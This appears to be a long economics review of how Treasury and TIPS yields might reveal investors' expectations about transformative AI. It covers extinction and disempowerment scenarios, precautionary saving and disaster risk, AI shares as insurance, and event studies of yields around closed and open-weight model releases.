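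There is more research on people's expectations of their own death. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found in *YOLO* that young people underestimate their chances of survival and old people overestimate theirs. They surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans, who used a slider to give their chance of living another one, two, five or ten years. According to an earlier version of the paper, an average 28-year-old man has a 99.4% chance of surviving the next five years but thinks it is 92.8%. That is equivalent to raising his hazard rate from 0.1% to 1.5% a year.

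People with larger errors of this kind were more likely to save nothing, even after allowing for income and education. Heimer and colleagues judge this link to be at least as strong as the one between financial literacy and saving. When they put the survey answers into a standard model of lifetime saving, the young save 26% less than they would if they knew their true chances of survival, and retirees run down their wealth 27% more slowly. These percentages come from the model, not from observed saving, but they suggest that a hazard rate of one or two percent a year is enough to matter for saving.

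The best evidence on causation comes from events that changed how long people expected to live, several of which Chow and colleagues review. In Malawi, a new AIDS therapy reached some areas before others, and Baranov and Kohler found that people saved more and spent more on education where it was available. In another study in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly pessimistic beliefs about their life expectancy, which led them to invest more in farming and livestock. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

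Education is a poor guide to saving, though, because people can't leave a degree to their children. Someone who expects to die young might skip university and still put money aside for the family, so the results on financial saving and livestock are more relevant. But all these studies probably understate how much a risk of extinction would affect saving by people who save for their heirs. They have nearly as much reason to save when only their own life is in danger, but none if their children will die too.

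None of this research measures interest rates. Two studies examine share prices during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a nuclear war appeared possible within days. Burdekin and Siklos collected daily prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico and concluded that investors saw very little risk of the crisis ending in the use of nuclear weapons. Finer found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. This shows that investors thought about the danger, but a fear of extinction wouldn't produce this pattern, because the location of a company's headquarters makes no difference if everyone dies. Investors seem to have imagined a war that would destroy some companies and leave people alive to own the rest.

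Bonds would be more informative than shares in a crisis like this. A 10% chance of extinction within the week should cut the price of every bond by about 10%, whatever its maturity. For a bond with three months left, this would raise the yearly yield by more than 40 percentage points.

### Objections to the hazard rate

Card players who are losing sometimes "play to their outs", which means they assume that the one card that can save them will come, because nothing they do matters otherwise. By the same reasoning, people who fear extinction should plan for a future without it and save as usual.

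Like the case for buying Anthropic's shares, this is sound advice on which investments to choose but not on whether to save or spend. People may still behave this way, because they would gain little from changing their plans. Suppose a woman has $2 million to spend over forty years, earns no interest and is not impatient. She would spend $50,000 a year. If she learns of a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years, and γ = 1, her best plan is to spend about $89,000 a year until then and $44,000 a year afterwards. But switching to this plan would benefit her only as much as spending 3.7% more every year under her old one. Many people pass up gains of that size, particularly when they would have to rely on a forecast and risk having less money in old age. If most people believe the forecast but keep their old plans, interest rates will barely move.

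Some people might spend their savings on trying to prevent the disaster instead of on enjoying themselves. Interest rates would still rise, because paying for safety research uses up savings just as paying for a cruise does.

A more serious objection is that nobody can collect on a bet on extinction. An investor who bets against overpriced bonds profits only if the price falls while markets still exist, which requires other investors to become afraid before extinction happens. Traders who foresee a boom can wait for it to raise interest rates, but rates may never rise before an extinction, and there are no markets afterwards.

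An investor who fears extinction can benefit at once, without having to win a bet, by selling her bonds and spending the money. But once she has sold them all and borrowed as much as lenders will allow, she can't move the price any further. Yields can therefore stay low even if a small group of investors is convinced that extinction is near. For extinction risk to show up in the yields on US government debt, a large share of the world's savers would have to be worried enough to change how much they spend.

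### Growth traded against extinction

The rule treats growth and extinction risk as separate numbers, but the same AI could bring both. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction faster growth is worth. In his simplest example, a society uses AI for some number of years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Because the growth is ten times the risk, one more year is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption. Jones starts from a value of about six, so another year is worthwhile at first.

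How long society keeps using AI depends heavily on γ. If γ = 1, the value of a year of life relative to consumption rises slowly as people get richer, and it reaches ten only when they consume 55 times as much as at the start. Society therefore uses AI for forty years and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, people soon value extra consumption much less and become much less willing to risk their lives for it. Society stops using AI after four or five years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached about 4%. Cautious people accept more risk if AI also cures diseases, because they then stand to gain years of life as well as consumption.

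Extinction risk would be hard to see in bond yields even in the reckless version of this example. With γ = 1, growth adds ten percentage points to the interest rate while AI is in use, and the hazard rate adds one. An economist looking only at yields would see a boom and might easily miss a one in three chance that AI would kill everyone. With γ = 2, growth adds twenty points and the hazard rate still adds one.

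AI companies or governments might not stop where the society in Jones's example does. Competition might push them to accept more risk than most people want, and λ could then be much higher relative to growth. If AI medicine lowered the ordinary risk of death, the effect on interest rates would be the opposite. People would have more years to save for, and the studies from Malawi suggest that they would save more, which would tend to lower rates.

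### If people survive but lose control

The 2022 survey behind the 10% figure covered both extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People who had permanently lost control of their future would still be alive, and some would still own bonds. How this prospect affects yields depends on how much they would consume and whether their bonds would still pay.

If the AI systems in charge kept people in great comfort, an extra dollar would be worth little to those people, and bond yields would rise as they do when investors expect abundance. An investor might regard that future as a catastrophe, but bond prices would be the same as if she welcomed it.

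Yields would fall if investors expected people to be poor and bonds to pay as promised. Suppose that when a thirty-year bond matures, people consume half as much as they otherwise would. With γ = 2, an extra dollar would be worth four times as much to them. A 10% chance of this outcome raises the bond's price by 30% and lowers its yield by 0.9 percentage points, whereas a 10% chance of extinction raises the yield by 0.4 points. If poverty made up a quarter of the risk and extinction the rest, the two effects would cancel. With γ = 1, poverty would have to make up half. So investors could fear unaligned AI a great deal without any change in yields.

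The third possibility is that whoever was in control would ignore old debts. A Treasury bond would then be worthless, as it would be after extinction, but people would still badly need the money. Its yield would rise by up to −ln(1 − p)/T, just as for extinction, while anything that people expected to be able to keep, such as food or tools, would become more valuable. We could not use the price ratio of TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds to distinguish this case from extinction, since an AI that refused to honour one would presumably refuse to honour the other.

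## How uncertainty and risk premia change the reading

Precautionary saving comes from a milder fear of future poverty, which people have whenever they are unsure how much they will be able to consume.

### The precautionary term

Suppose a woman who consumes $50,000 this year is equally likely to consume $60,000 or $40,000 next year. With γ = 2, an extra dollar next year is worth 0.69 times as much to her as a dollar today if her consumption rises, and 1.56 times as much if it falls. On average, she values the future dollar 13% more than if she were sure of consuming $50,000 again, so she will lend at a lower interest rate.

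To add this to the Ramsey rule, economists usually assume that the logarithm of consumption growth follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation σ. An extra dollar next year is then worth, on average,

e^(−ρ − γg + ½γ²σ²)

times as much as a dollar today. A dollar lent now becomes e^r dollars, so lending one more dollar makes no difference to her when

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ².

In ordinary times the last term hardly matters. Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, puts the standard deviation of growth in American consumption per person at 1.7% for 1954 to 2004. With γ = 2 and σ = 2%, uncertainty lowers the interest rate by 0.08 percentage points. With σ = 10%, it lowers the rate by 2 points, about 1.9 points more. But an economy with that σ would be so unstable that, even with average growth of 2%, consumption would fall by about 8% or more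 in one year out of six.

This calculation holds the mean of log growth fixed, so greater uncertainty slightly raises average consumption. If AI made consumption more uncertain without raising its average, the rate would fall by 2.9 points instead of 1.9.

Greater uncertainty cancels the effect of faster growth on the interest rate if σ² rises by 2/γ times the increase in g. Suppose investors raise their estimate of g from 2% to 5%. To offset this, σ would have to rise from 2% to about 17% with γ = 2, or to 11% with γ = 5. To offset growth of 30%, σ would have to reach 53% with γ = 2, and it is hard to imagine a whole economy varying that much from year to year. Ordinary volatility could therefore offset the effect of a moderate boom but probably not an explosive one. The moderate case is a real possibility, since *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter,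 2026) infers from AI spending that investors expect high growth but are very unsure of it.

### Doubt about the long-run growth rate

Good and bad years partly offset each other over a few decades, but the effect of a mistake about the long-run growth rate grows every year, so it matters much more for long bonds.

Suppose growth will be steady, but investors don't know at what rate. Their estimate has a standard deviation of s. After T years, the logarithm of consumption has a standard deviation of sT and a variance of s²T². Spreading the effect over the life of the bond, as a yield does, lowers the yearly yield by

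½γ²s²T.

With γ = 2 and s = 1 percentage point, the thirty-year yield falls by 0.6 points and the ten-year yield by 0.2. If s is 3 points, they fall by 5.4 and 1.8 points. Since AI forecasters disagree about whether growth will stay near 2% or reach 30%, a standard deviation of 3 points seems modest.

The formula is unreliable when uncertainty about growth is large, because it then depends on very unlikely outcomes. With γ = 2, ρ = 1% and average expected growth of 5%, the thirty-year yield would be 11% if investors were certain of the 5%. If they instead think growth will be either 0% or 10%, with equal odds, the yield falls to 3.3%, because almost all of the bond's value comes from the outcome without growth. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation (5 points) gives a yield of −4%. The difference of more than 7 points comes from the tail of the normal distribution,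 which includes a small chance that the economy shrinks for thirty years in a row. No data can show how much weight investors give to that outcome.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for this kind of doubt around AI releases. They used TIPS yields to calculate the interest rates investors could lock in for periods starting ten years ahead and lasting from one to ten years. If the releases had made investors less sure about long-run growth, rates for the longer periods should have fallen more. Rates for shorter and longer periods fell by about the same amount, and the small difference was no bigger than on randomly chosen dates. This is some evidence against doubt as the explanation, although the test assumes the doubt is normally distributed and so is poorly suited to an all-or-nothing transformation.

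### Disasters that people survive

Barro studied economic disasters, a more dramatic source of uncertainty. He counted 60 falls of 15% or more in output per person across 35 countries during the twentieth century, excluding the demobilisations after the world wars. That puts a country's chance of entering such a disaster at 1.7% a year. The falls ranged from 15% to 64% and averaged 29%.

If consumption falls by a fraction b, an extra dollar is worth 1/(1 − b)^γ times as much as before. A yearly chance d of such a disaster therefore changes the safe interest rate by

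−d × [1/(1 − b)^γ − 1].

With γ = 2, a 1% yearly chance that consumption will halve lowers the interest rate by 3 points, whereas a 1% yearly chance of extinction raises it by 1 point. An equally likely 29% fall in consumption, Barro's average, would offset the effect of the extinction risk. Deeper disasters lower the rate more, as long as bondholders survive to be repaid.

Barro used disasters to explain why safe interest rates are so low. With γ = 4 and no disasters, his model gives a real rate of 12.7%, while short-term government debt in the large rich economies has earned less than 2% on average. Adding his 60 contractions to the model lowers the rate by about 11 percentage points. More than a quarter of this reduction comes from two cases, Germany and Greece around the Second World War, where output per person fell by 64%.

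The reduction shrinks to about 9 points if governments partly default in 40% of disasters, as Barro assumes. History supports this assumption. Government debt lost 9% a year in the First World War and 18% in the Second, mostly through inflation. TIPS would have protected their owners against that inflation, but not against the forced conversions of government bonds that Belgium and the Netherlands carried out after 1945. In the Great Depression, by contrast, short-term government debt earned 7.5% a year after inflation while shares lost 15.3%.

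The table sorts AI scenarios by their effect on yields.

| What investors expect | Value of an extra dollar at maturity | Does the bond pay? | Effect on yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | None | Nobody is left to collect | Rises |
| Abundance for nearly everyone | Very low | Yes | Rises |
| An AI-assisted pandemic or war that most people survive | High | If the government can still pay | Falls |
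| Mass unemployment, with a few owners taking the gains | High for workers | Probably | Falls if workers' saving sets the price |
| AI systems take control and cancel old debts | High | No | Rises |

Survivable disasters lower long yields mainly when the damage lasts or the danger continues for decades. A depression that began in 2030 and ended by 2035 would have little direct effect on the value of a payment in 2056.

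Barro kept the chance of disaster constant. Xavier Gabaix later let the severity of disasters vary over time, so bad news can move prices before any disaster happens. On this view, an AI release that frightens investors could lower yields the same day.

### Separating risk from timing

In the formulas so far, γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike consuming more in some years than in others. These are different attitudes, since someone might refuse to bet a tenth of her savings on a coin toss but be happy to spend little this year so she can travel next year.

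"Recursive" preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin introduced in 1989, keep the two apart. Risk aversion is still γ, while a second number, ψ, measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. (The simpler model assumes that ψ = 1/γ.) If growth varies independently from year to year, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/ψ − ½[γ + (γ − 1)/ψ]σ².

The table applies this to investors who come to expect faster and more uncertain growth, with g rising from 2% to 5% and σ from 2% to 10%. The effects are in percentage points.

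| γ | ψ | Effect of faster growth | Effect of uncertainty | Change in interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | +6.0 | −1.9 | +4.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +6.0 | −6.2 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | +2.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 |

The same beliefs about AI could therefore raise or lower the interest rate, depending on two numbers that economists have never estimated reliably. The effect of extinction doesn't have this ambiguity, since recursive preferences leave it unchanged, as Chow and colleagues note.

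The main argument for separating the two attitudes is that it helps explain low safe rates without assuming disasters. Economists need a high γ to explain the high returns on shares, but in the simple rule that also makes the safe rate far too high, as in Barro's 12.7%. With recursive preferences, people can be very risk-averse without requiring a high interest rate whenever the economy grows. In the best-known model of this kind, by Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron, people also worry about slow, persistent changes in the growth rate, which is close to the uncertainty that AI creates.

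*Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026) collects the objections to that model. The data do not show the predictability in consumption growth that it requires, estimates of ψ are in dispute, and people in the model would give up an implausible amount to learn early how the economy will turn out. But keeping the two attitudes together makes some research on AI harder to interpret. The scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) use the simpler preferences and are extremely sensitive to γ, and there is no way to tell how much of that sensitivity reflects attitudes to risk.

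### AI shares as insurance

Investors who fear losing out to AI can also buy shares in AI companies, which should do well if that happens. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) works out how this affects share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents produced nearly all of the paper from them. His preface lists the faults he found, including a false proposition about when households would block AI development, but the results on share prices don't depend on that proposition.

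The model contains a typical household, which sets the prices of public shares, and a group of AI owners. The owners hold founders' stakes, shares in unlisted companies and claims on companies that don't exist yet, none of which the household can buy. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can do. If one happens, total consumption jumps by 50% but the household's share halves, so it consumes 25% less than before. The owners receive all the gains and part of what the household used to consume.

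Listed AI companies initially pay 15% of all dividends, and a singularity raises this to 32%. Since total dividends also rise by half, AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by only 20%. With γ = 4, the household values an extra dollar 3.2 times as much after its loss. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs the money, so it will pay a high price for them even if it expects no unusual profit on average. The shares are only partial insurance because most of the gains from a singularity go to assets the household can't buy.

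Chen measures the effect by the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend. If the chance of a singularity is 0.1% a year, the ratio is 10.4 for AI shares and 9.8 for other shares. At 0.5%, the ratios are 15.5 and 11.1. At 1%, they are 26.5 and 13.3, so AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares.

Extinction risk shrinks this difference. Shares pay nothing after extinction, so they are less likely to pay out as insurance if some singularities kill everyone. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and one in five singularities ends in extinction, the ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

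Chen doesn't report bond yields, but the model's equations also determine the price of a safe one-year bond. A 1% yearly chance of a singularity without extinction lowers the safe interest rate from about 12.8% to 10.4%. If one singularity in five is fatal, the rate is 11.1%. More than two-thirds of singularities would have to be fatal before the prospect raised the rate at all. (The levels are far too high, for the same reason as in Barro's model without disasters, so only the changes are informative.)

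These results depend on the household becoming poorer. If its share of consumption fell by a fifth instead of a half, it would consume 20% more after a singularity, and a 1% yearly chance of one would raise the safe rate by about half a percentage point. Government policy could also keep the household from becoming poorer. In a more extreme example, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the owners would leave the household with 3.5 times its old consumption, even after a good deal of waste. Investors who expect such a tax have little need for insurance against AI.

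The evidence for the model is thin. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is consistent with the model but also with the simpler explanation that technology companies earned more and investors expect this to continue. Chen also chose the size of the household's loss for illustration. The model does show that fear of AI can cause both expensive AI shares and low bond yields. Maresca's model points the same way, with an equity premium that widens from 6% to over 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution.

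### What an observed yield contains

The formulas above describe a perfectly safe real bond that anyone can trade at no cost. Actual yields contain several other things. Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), in *Tips from TIPS*, a Federal Reserve note, divide them up as follows:

TIPS yield = expected real short-term rates + real term premium + liquidity premium

Ordinary yield = expected real short-term rates + real term premium + expected inflation + inflation risk premium

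The inflation risk premium compensates holders of ordinary bonds for the chance that inflation will be higher than they expect. In the 1970s, investors feared that high inflation and a slump would arrive together, so they wanted extra yield for holding bonds that would do badly in a slump. More recently they have associated slumps with low inflation, which makes ordinary bonds a kind of insurance against slumps and can make the premium negative.

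Suppose investors expect real short-term rates to average 1% and inflation to average 2.4% over ten years. They also require a real term premium of 0.6 points, an inflation risk premium of 0.3 and, for TIPS, a liquidity premium of 0.2. The TIPS then yields 1.8% and the ordinary bond 4.3%. An analyst sees only these two yields and has to work out the other five numbers from them.

Economists separate expected short-term rates from premiums using models in which a few hidden factors drive bond yields at every maturity. A model estimates from past data how quickly short-term rates return to normal after a change, forecasts those rates, and attributes most of the remaining yield to premiums. The forecast is the weak point because real rates move so slowly that a few decades of data contain only a few complete swings, and models tend to underestimate how long rates take to return to normal. Expected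 rates several years ahead then hardly change, so the model attributes nearly every movement in long yields to a change in the premium.

Researchers deal with this differently. Kim and colleagues add surveys of professional forecasters to their data. Other models leave out the liquidity premium or use only TIPS. In 2019, estimates of the long-run real rate, including those from models of the wider economy, ranged from 0.5% to 2%. Estimates from the four models that Christensen and Rudebusch use still differ by about one percentage point, but their changes over time are more similar. All four rose by between 0.96 and 1.47 points from their lows in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

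Liquidity has also distorted the record. The Federal Reserve's chart data for the 2019 note show that the TIPS liquidity premium was around 1 percentage point until 2003, fell close to zero by 2005 and peaked sharply in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009. The American yields that Chow and colleagues compared with later growth begin in 1999, so part of the fall in those yields in the early years came from the shrinking premium rather than from growth.

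If investors think a transformation is merely possible, an error of one percentage point in the estimated premiums on a thirty-year yield is enough to move the implied chance of extinction or abundance from zero to 26%. But if they were certain that growth would jump from 2% to 30%, the same error would move the implied date of the jump by only about a year (with γ = 1).

It isn't clear that analysts should remove every premium. They should remove the liquidity premium, which doesn't reflect beliefs about AI, but the real term premium may partly reflect them. Bad news about long-run growth lowers interest rates and raises the price of long bonds, so investors who are unsure about growth will accept a lower yield on these bonds as protection against disappointment. This may appear in a model as a lower term premium, and removing that premium would also remove some of the evidence that investors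 are uncertain about AI.

Christensen and Rudebusch remove the term premium to estimate where short-term rates will settle, which they measure by the average rate investors expect between five and ten years ahead. That is a sensible question for a central bank, but the period excludes a transformation that investors expect in 2045. The raw thirty-year yield covers that date, but it also includes all the premiums.

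## Bond yields around the release of AI models

Nobody knows what bond yields would be without AI, but changes over a few weeks are easier to interpret, because other things that affect yields, namely people's impatience, the age of the population and the normal rate of growth, hardly change that quickly. Economists therefore use event studies, which test whether prices move unusually around the dates of a certain kind of news. For AI, the natural dates to try are those when companies release new models.

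Andrews and Farboodi examine 30 of these dates in the July 2026 version of their paper. They find that yields fell around the releases, mainly when forecasters also came to expect advanced AI sooner. The 2023 argument implies that long-term yields should instead rise when investors learn that AI is advancing faster than they had thought.

### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI because these companies' models ranked near the top most consistently on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They included the major new versions of each company's main model, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out on the same day, so the 31 releases fall on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

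The study followed yields for 15 or 30 trading days (about three or six weeks) on each side of a release. The window opens before the release because outsiders often see a model early. METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

In a simple average over the 30 dates, Treasury yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a twenty-year bond by about 2%.

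A simple average can mislead here because the windows overlap. On an average trading day in 2025, nearly four of the 30-day windows were open at once, so a single sharp fall in yields could count four times. To deal with this, they adopted a regression from Björkegren (2026), *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*:

change in yield on day t = sum of α_j over all open windows + other news.

Here j is the number of trading days since a release, negative before it. 6 August 2025 was one day after the release of Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before that of GPT-5, so it falls in both 15-day windows, and the change in yield that day is α₁ + α₋₁ plus the effect of other news. Adding up the estimates of α_j over the whole window gives the total effect of a typical release.

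This correction for overlap works only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. If some releases matter more than others, the estimate for one day of the window includes effects from other days. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this but think an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Could the fall be chance?

Bond yields respond to inflation reports, central bank speeches and many other things, so they might have fallen around these dates by chance. Andrews and Farboodi test this in two main ways.

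A permutation test replaces the real release dates with random ones. The regression was run on each of 5,000 sets of random trading days, with as many dates in each year as the real set. If 2% of the random sets showed a fall at least as large as the real one, doubling this to allow for equally unusual rises would give a p-value of 0.04. This means that a change at least this unusual would occur 4% of the time if releases had no effect. The test assumes that companies were equally likely to release their models on any trading day of the year.

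That assumption fails if companies hurry to release a model after a rival does. A time-shift test avoids the problem by keeping the real release dates, including any clusters, and shifting the yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If releases have no effect, the true alignment should look no different from the shifted ones. But the test assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout the period. It also requires 199 trading days of data after each release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight dates after 7 July 2025, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

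The table gives the p-values for all releases together.

| | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year Treasury bond | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Ten-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| All maturities, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |

The last row corrects for multiple testing, since anyone who checks a dozen yields has a good chance of finding one that looks unusual. The corrected test compares the most extreme change among all the yields with the most extreme change in each random set. Only one of the four corrected p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. A single p-value for both windows is double the smaller of the two, or 0.08 with random dates and 0.16 with shifted yields. The 30 releases therefore provide suggestive but not strong evidence that yields fell.

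The 30-day results are weaker partly because longer windows include more unrelated news. Yields moved normally until 10 to 15 days before a release and then began to fall, which is a reason to prefer the shorter window. Picking a window after seeing the results would overstate the evidence, but the 15-day window was already the main one in the 2025 versions of the paper.

### Releases that brought advanced AI nearer

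A release can also disappoint, so the average across releases may mix good news with bad. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. More than 1,900 people there have predicted when a single AI system will first pass a demanding Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human), show general skill with robots and do well on several tests of knowledge. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the median forecast date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

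The fall in yields comes almost entirely from the 17 releases. With 15-day windows, their corrected p-values are 0.007 using random dates and 0.030 using shifted yields. With 30-day windows, they are 0.040 and 0.120. For the other 13 releases, every corrected p-value is above 0.7.

A clear fall in one small group and no clear change in another don't prove that the groups differ. A rank correlation is a more direct test. It ranks the 30 releases by the change in yield and by the change in the forecast date, then measures how well the two rankings agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. With 15-day windows, the correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS and 0.59 for twenty-year Treasury bonds, with a corrected p-value of 0.003. With 30-day windows, no correlation was above 0.26, and the corrected p-value was 0.44.

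The figure of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence. The test treats the releases as 30 separate observations, but 12 of the dates are within a week of another one. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so their windows cover almost the same days and must show almost the same changes in both yields and forecasts. Counting such pairs as separate observations makes the agreement between the rankings seem less likely to be due to chance than it is.

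Björkegren split a different set of 47 models in a similar way and found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date nearer and those that pushed it back. Anyone can download many of the models he added, and these models affect the result.

It is also odd that yields didn't rise when forecasters were disappointed. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases weren't really bad news. Metaculus also has a question on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The probability rose three times and fell once around the 13 releases that pushed back the date in the first question, with an average rise of 0.5 percentage points. It rose seven times and fell once around the other 17, with an average rise of 1.3 points. If investors care about how capable AI will eventually become, even the 13 disappointing releases may have been mildly encouraging.

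There is little evidence for this explanation. By autumn 2023 the probability was already above 95% and had almost no room to rise, so nearly all the difference comes from 2022 and 2023. Only two of the 13 disappointing releases were that early. Another possibility is that yields did rise a little around disappointing releases, but 13 cases are too few to show it.

### What changed between versions

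The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), covered 15 usable releases from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek. It left out 2025 because of that year's tariff announcements and other policy changes. Yields fell by an average of nearly 12 basis points over the 15-day window, and the paper concluded that recent releases might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. The 2026 version drops this conclusion and says only that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

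In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi switched from means to medians so that one extreme release would matter less. The p-value was 0.038 for the thirty-year Treasury yield but 0.150 for the ten-year yield. The changes in yields around releases were of ordinary size but tended to be downward. This surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected releases to cause unusually large changes in either direction.

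That test was unlikely to detect an effect, though. Suppose six-week changes in yields average zero and have a standard deviation of 35 basis points. Their average size, ignoring direction, is then 28 basis points. If each release shifted the change in yields down by 12 basis points, that average size would rise only to about 30, and fifteen releases are too few to detect such a small difference.

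Some release dates also changed. For OpenAI's o1, the September 2025 version used 5 December 2024, when the full model came out, while the 2026 version uses 12 September 2024, when the preview came out. The date for Google's Gemini 2.0 moved from December 2024 to January 2025, and the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 moved from March to May 2024. Each choice is defensible, but researchers evidently have some freedom in deciding when a model "came out", and no single rule for the dates would remove it.

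### What the fall would mean for investors' beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi infer changes in beliefs from the fall in yields, using the interest rates that TIPS yields imply for periods starting ten years ahead. The average release lowered these rates by 0.098 percentage points compared with the average date in the sample. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates showed a larger fall.

Leaving out uncertainty, which they found to play little part, the earlier rule is r = ρ + λ + γg, with λ now covering abundance as well as extinction. If people's impatience stays the same, a change in the interest rate is

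change in r = change in λ + γ × change in g.

If only λ changed, investors must have lowered it by 0.098 percentage points. If only expected growth changed and γ = 2, they must have lowered g by half as much, 0.049 points, because each point of growth moves the interest rate by two points. With γ = 5, they must have lowered g by 0.02 points. Investors could also have become more optimistic about growth while lowering λ. With γ = 2, raising g by 0.05 points and lowering λ by about 0.2 would produce the same fall in the interest rate.

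These amounts are plausible for one release but not when added up over thirty. The totals imply that investors cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. If people expected consumption to grow by about 2% a year in 2022, the first cut would leave them expecting only about 0.5%. The second cut is possible only if investors initially put the chance at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 26% per decade. They would then have had to lose most of this belief during three years of rapid AI progress.

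Repeated surprises in the same direction are also hard to explain, because investors should learn to expect them, and yields would then adjust in advance. A long run of such surprises is possible but becomes less plausible as it continues. The thirty-year real yield also rose overall, from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, so other influences would have had to outweigh all the falls around releases.

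Multiplying by thirty overstates the total because the windows overlap. Thirty windows of 60 daily changes make 1,800, but the whole period has only about 800 trading days. The conversion uses simple averages, without the regression's correction for overlap, so it counts many days more than once. The sum is therefore not a good estimate of how far beliefs moved between 2022 and 2025. Still, even a third of it would be a large change, in the opposite direction to the one the 2023 argument predicts.

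Andrews and Farboodi also consider the conversion restrictive because it treats the economy as one household and Treasury bonds as safe. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) doubt that falling yields show pessimism about growth at all.

A change in λ alone would not affect the ratio of ordinary Treasury bond prices to TIPS prices. This ratio hardly moved at short maturities but rose for bonds of nine years or more. The rise is significant at the 10% level, and more clearly so at longer maturities. It suggests that investors lowered their expectations of long-run inflation.

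Andrews and Farboodi say this strongly rejects the idea that changing odds of an extreme outcome alone explain the change in yields. "Strongly" seems like an overstatement, because the result is only marginally significant at many maturities. The result is also weaker evidence about real yields than about ordinary ones. Lower odds of an extreme outcome could account for the whole fall in TIPS yields, while lower expected inflation made ordinary yields fall further. The ratio would then have moved as it did.

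### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all the releases in these studies were of closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them. Some companies instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, modify and run it. Björkegren studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases between November 2022 and August 2025. The open-weight models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, with some from Google and OpenAI.

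He used 15-day windows and estimated separate effects for the two kinds of model in one regression. The table shows the change in thirty-year yields by the end of the window, in basis points, with p-values in brackets.

| | Closed models | Open-weight models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |
| TIPS | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |

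When he combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. This would resolve the puzzle of the implausible total, because the falls in yields around closed models and the rises around open ones would roughly cancel. Real yields moved only about half as much as ordinary yields, since expected inflation also fell around closed releases and rose around open ones.

If the pattern is real, yields respond to more than how advanced the technology is. Open and closed models work in much the same way. Open ones are usually somewhat less capable, but when Björkegren split the releases by their Arena scores or by their distance from the best model of the time, he found no consistent difference. The open models' country of origin didn't explain the pattern either. Investors may care who will profit from AI, or how widely other companies will invest in using it.

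His results held up fairly well under several checks. When he kept the real release dates but randomly reassigned them to the open and closed groups, the difference between the groups was usually smaller than the real one. The real difference also remained after he controlled for other economic news and when he used windows of 5 and 30 days, though it was smaller with the 5-day window. The rise around open-weight models is less certain. In some of the tests with news controls, it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and when he used medians, most of the rise was within the range that 90% of random dates produce.

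The difference between open and closed models could also be due to chance. Björkegren compared releases along several dimensions, of which licensing stood out, and his p-values don't adjust for the number of comparisons. Timing is another problem, because seven of the 23 open-weight releases came within a week of a closed one. For example, OpenAI released an open-weight model on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. The regression can separate the effects of such close releases only by assuming that they add together. However, the simple medians, which don't use this assumption, also show a rise in yields of about 10 basis points for open models and a fall of about 10 for closed ones.

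### What else could have moved yields

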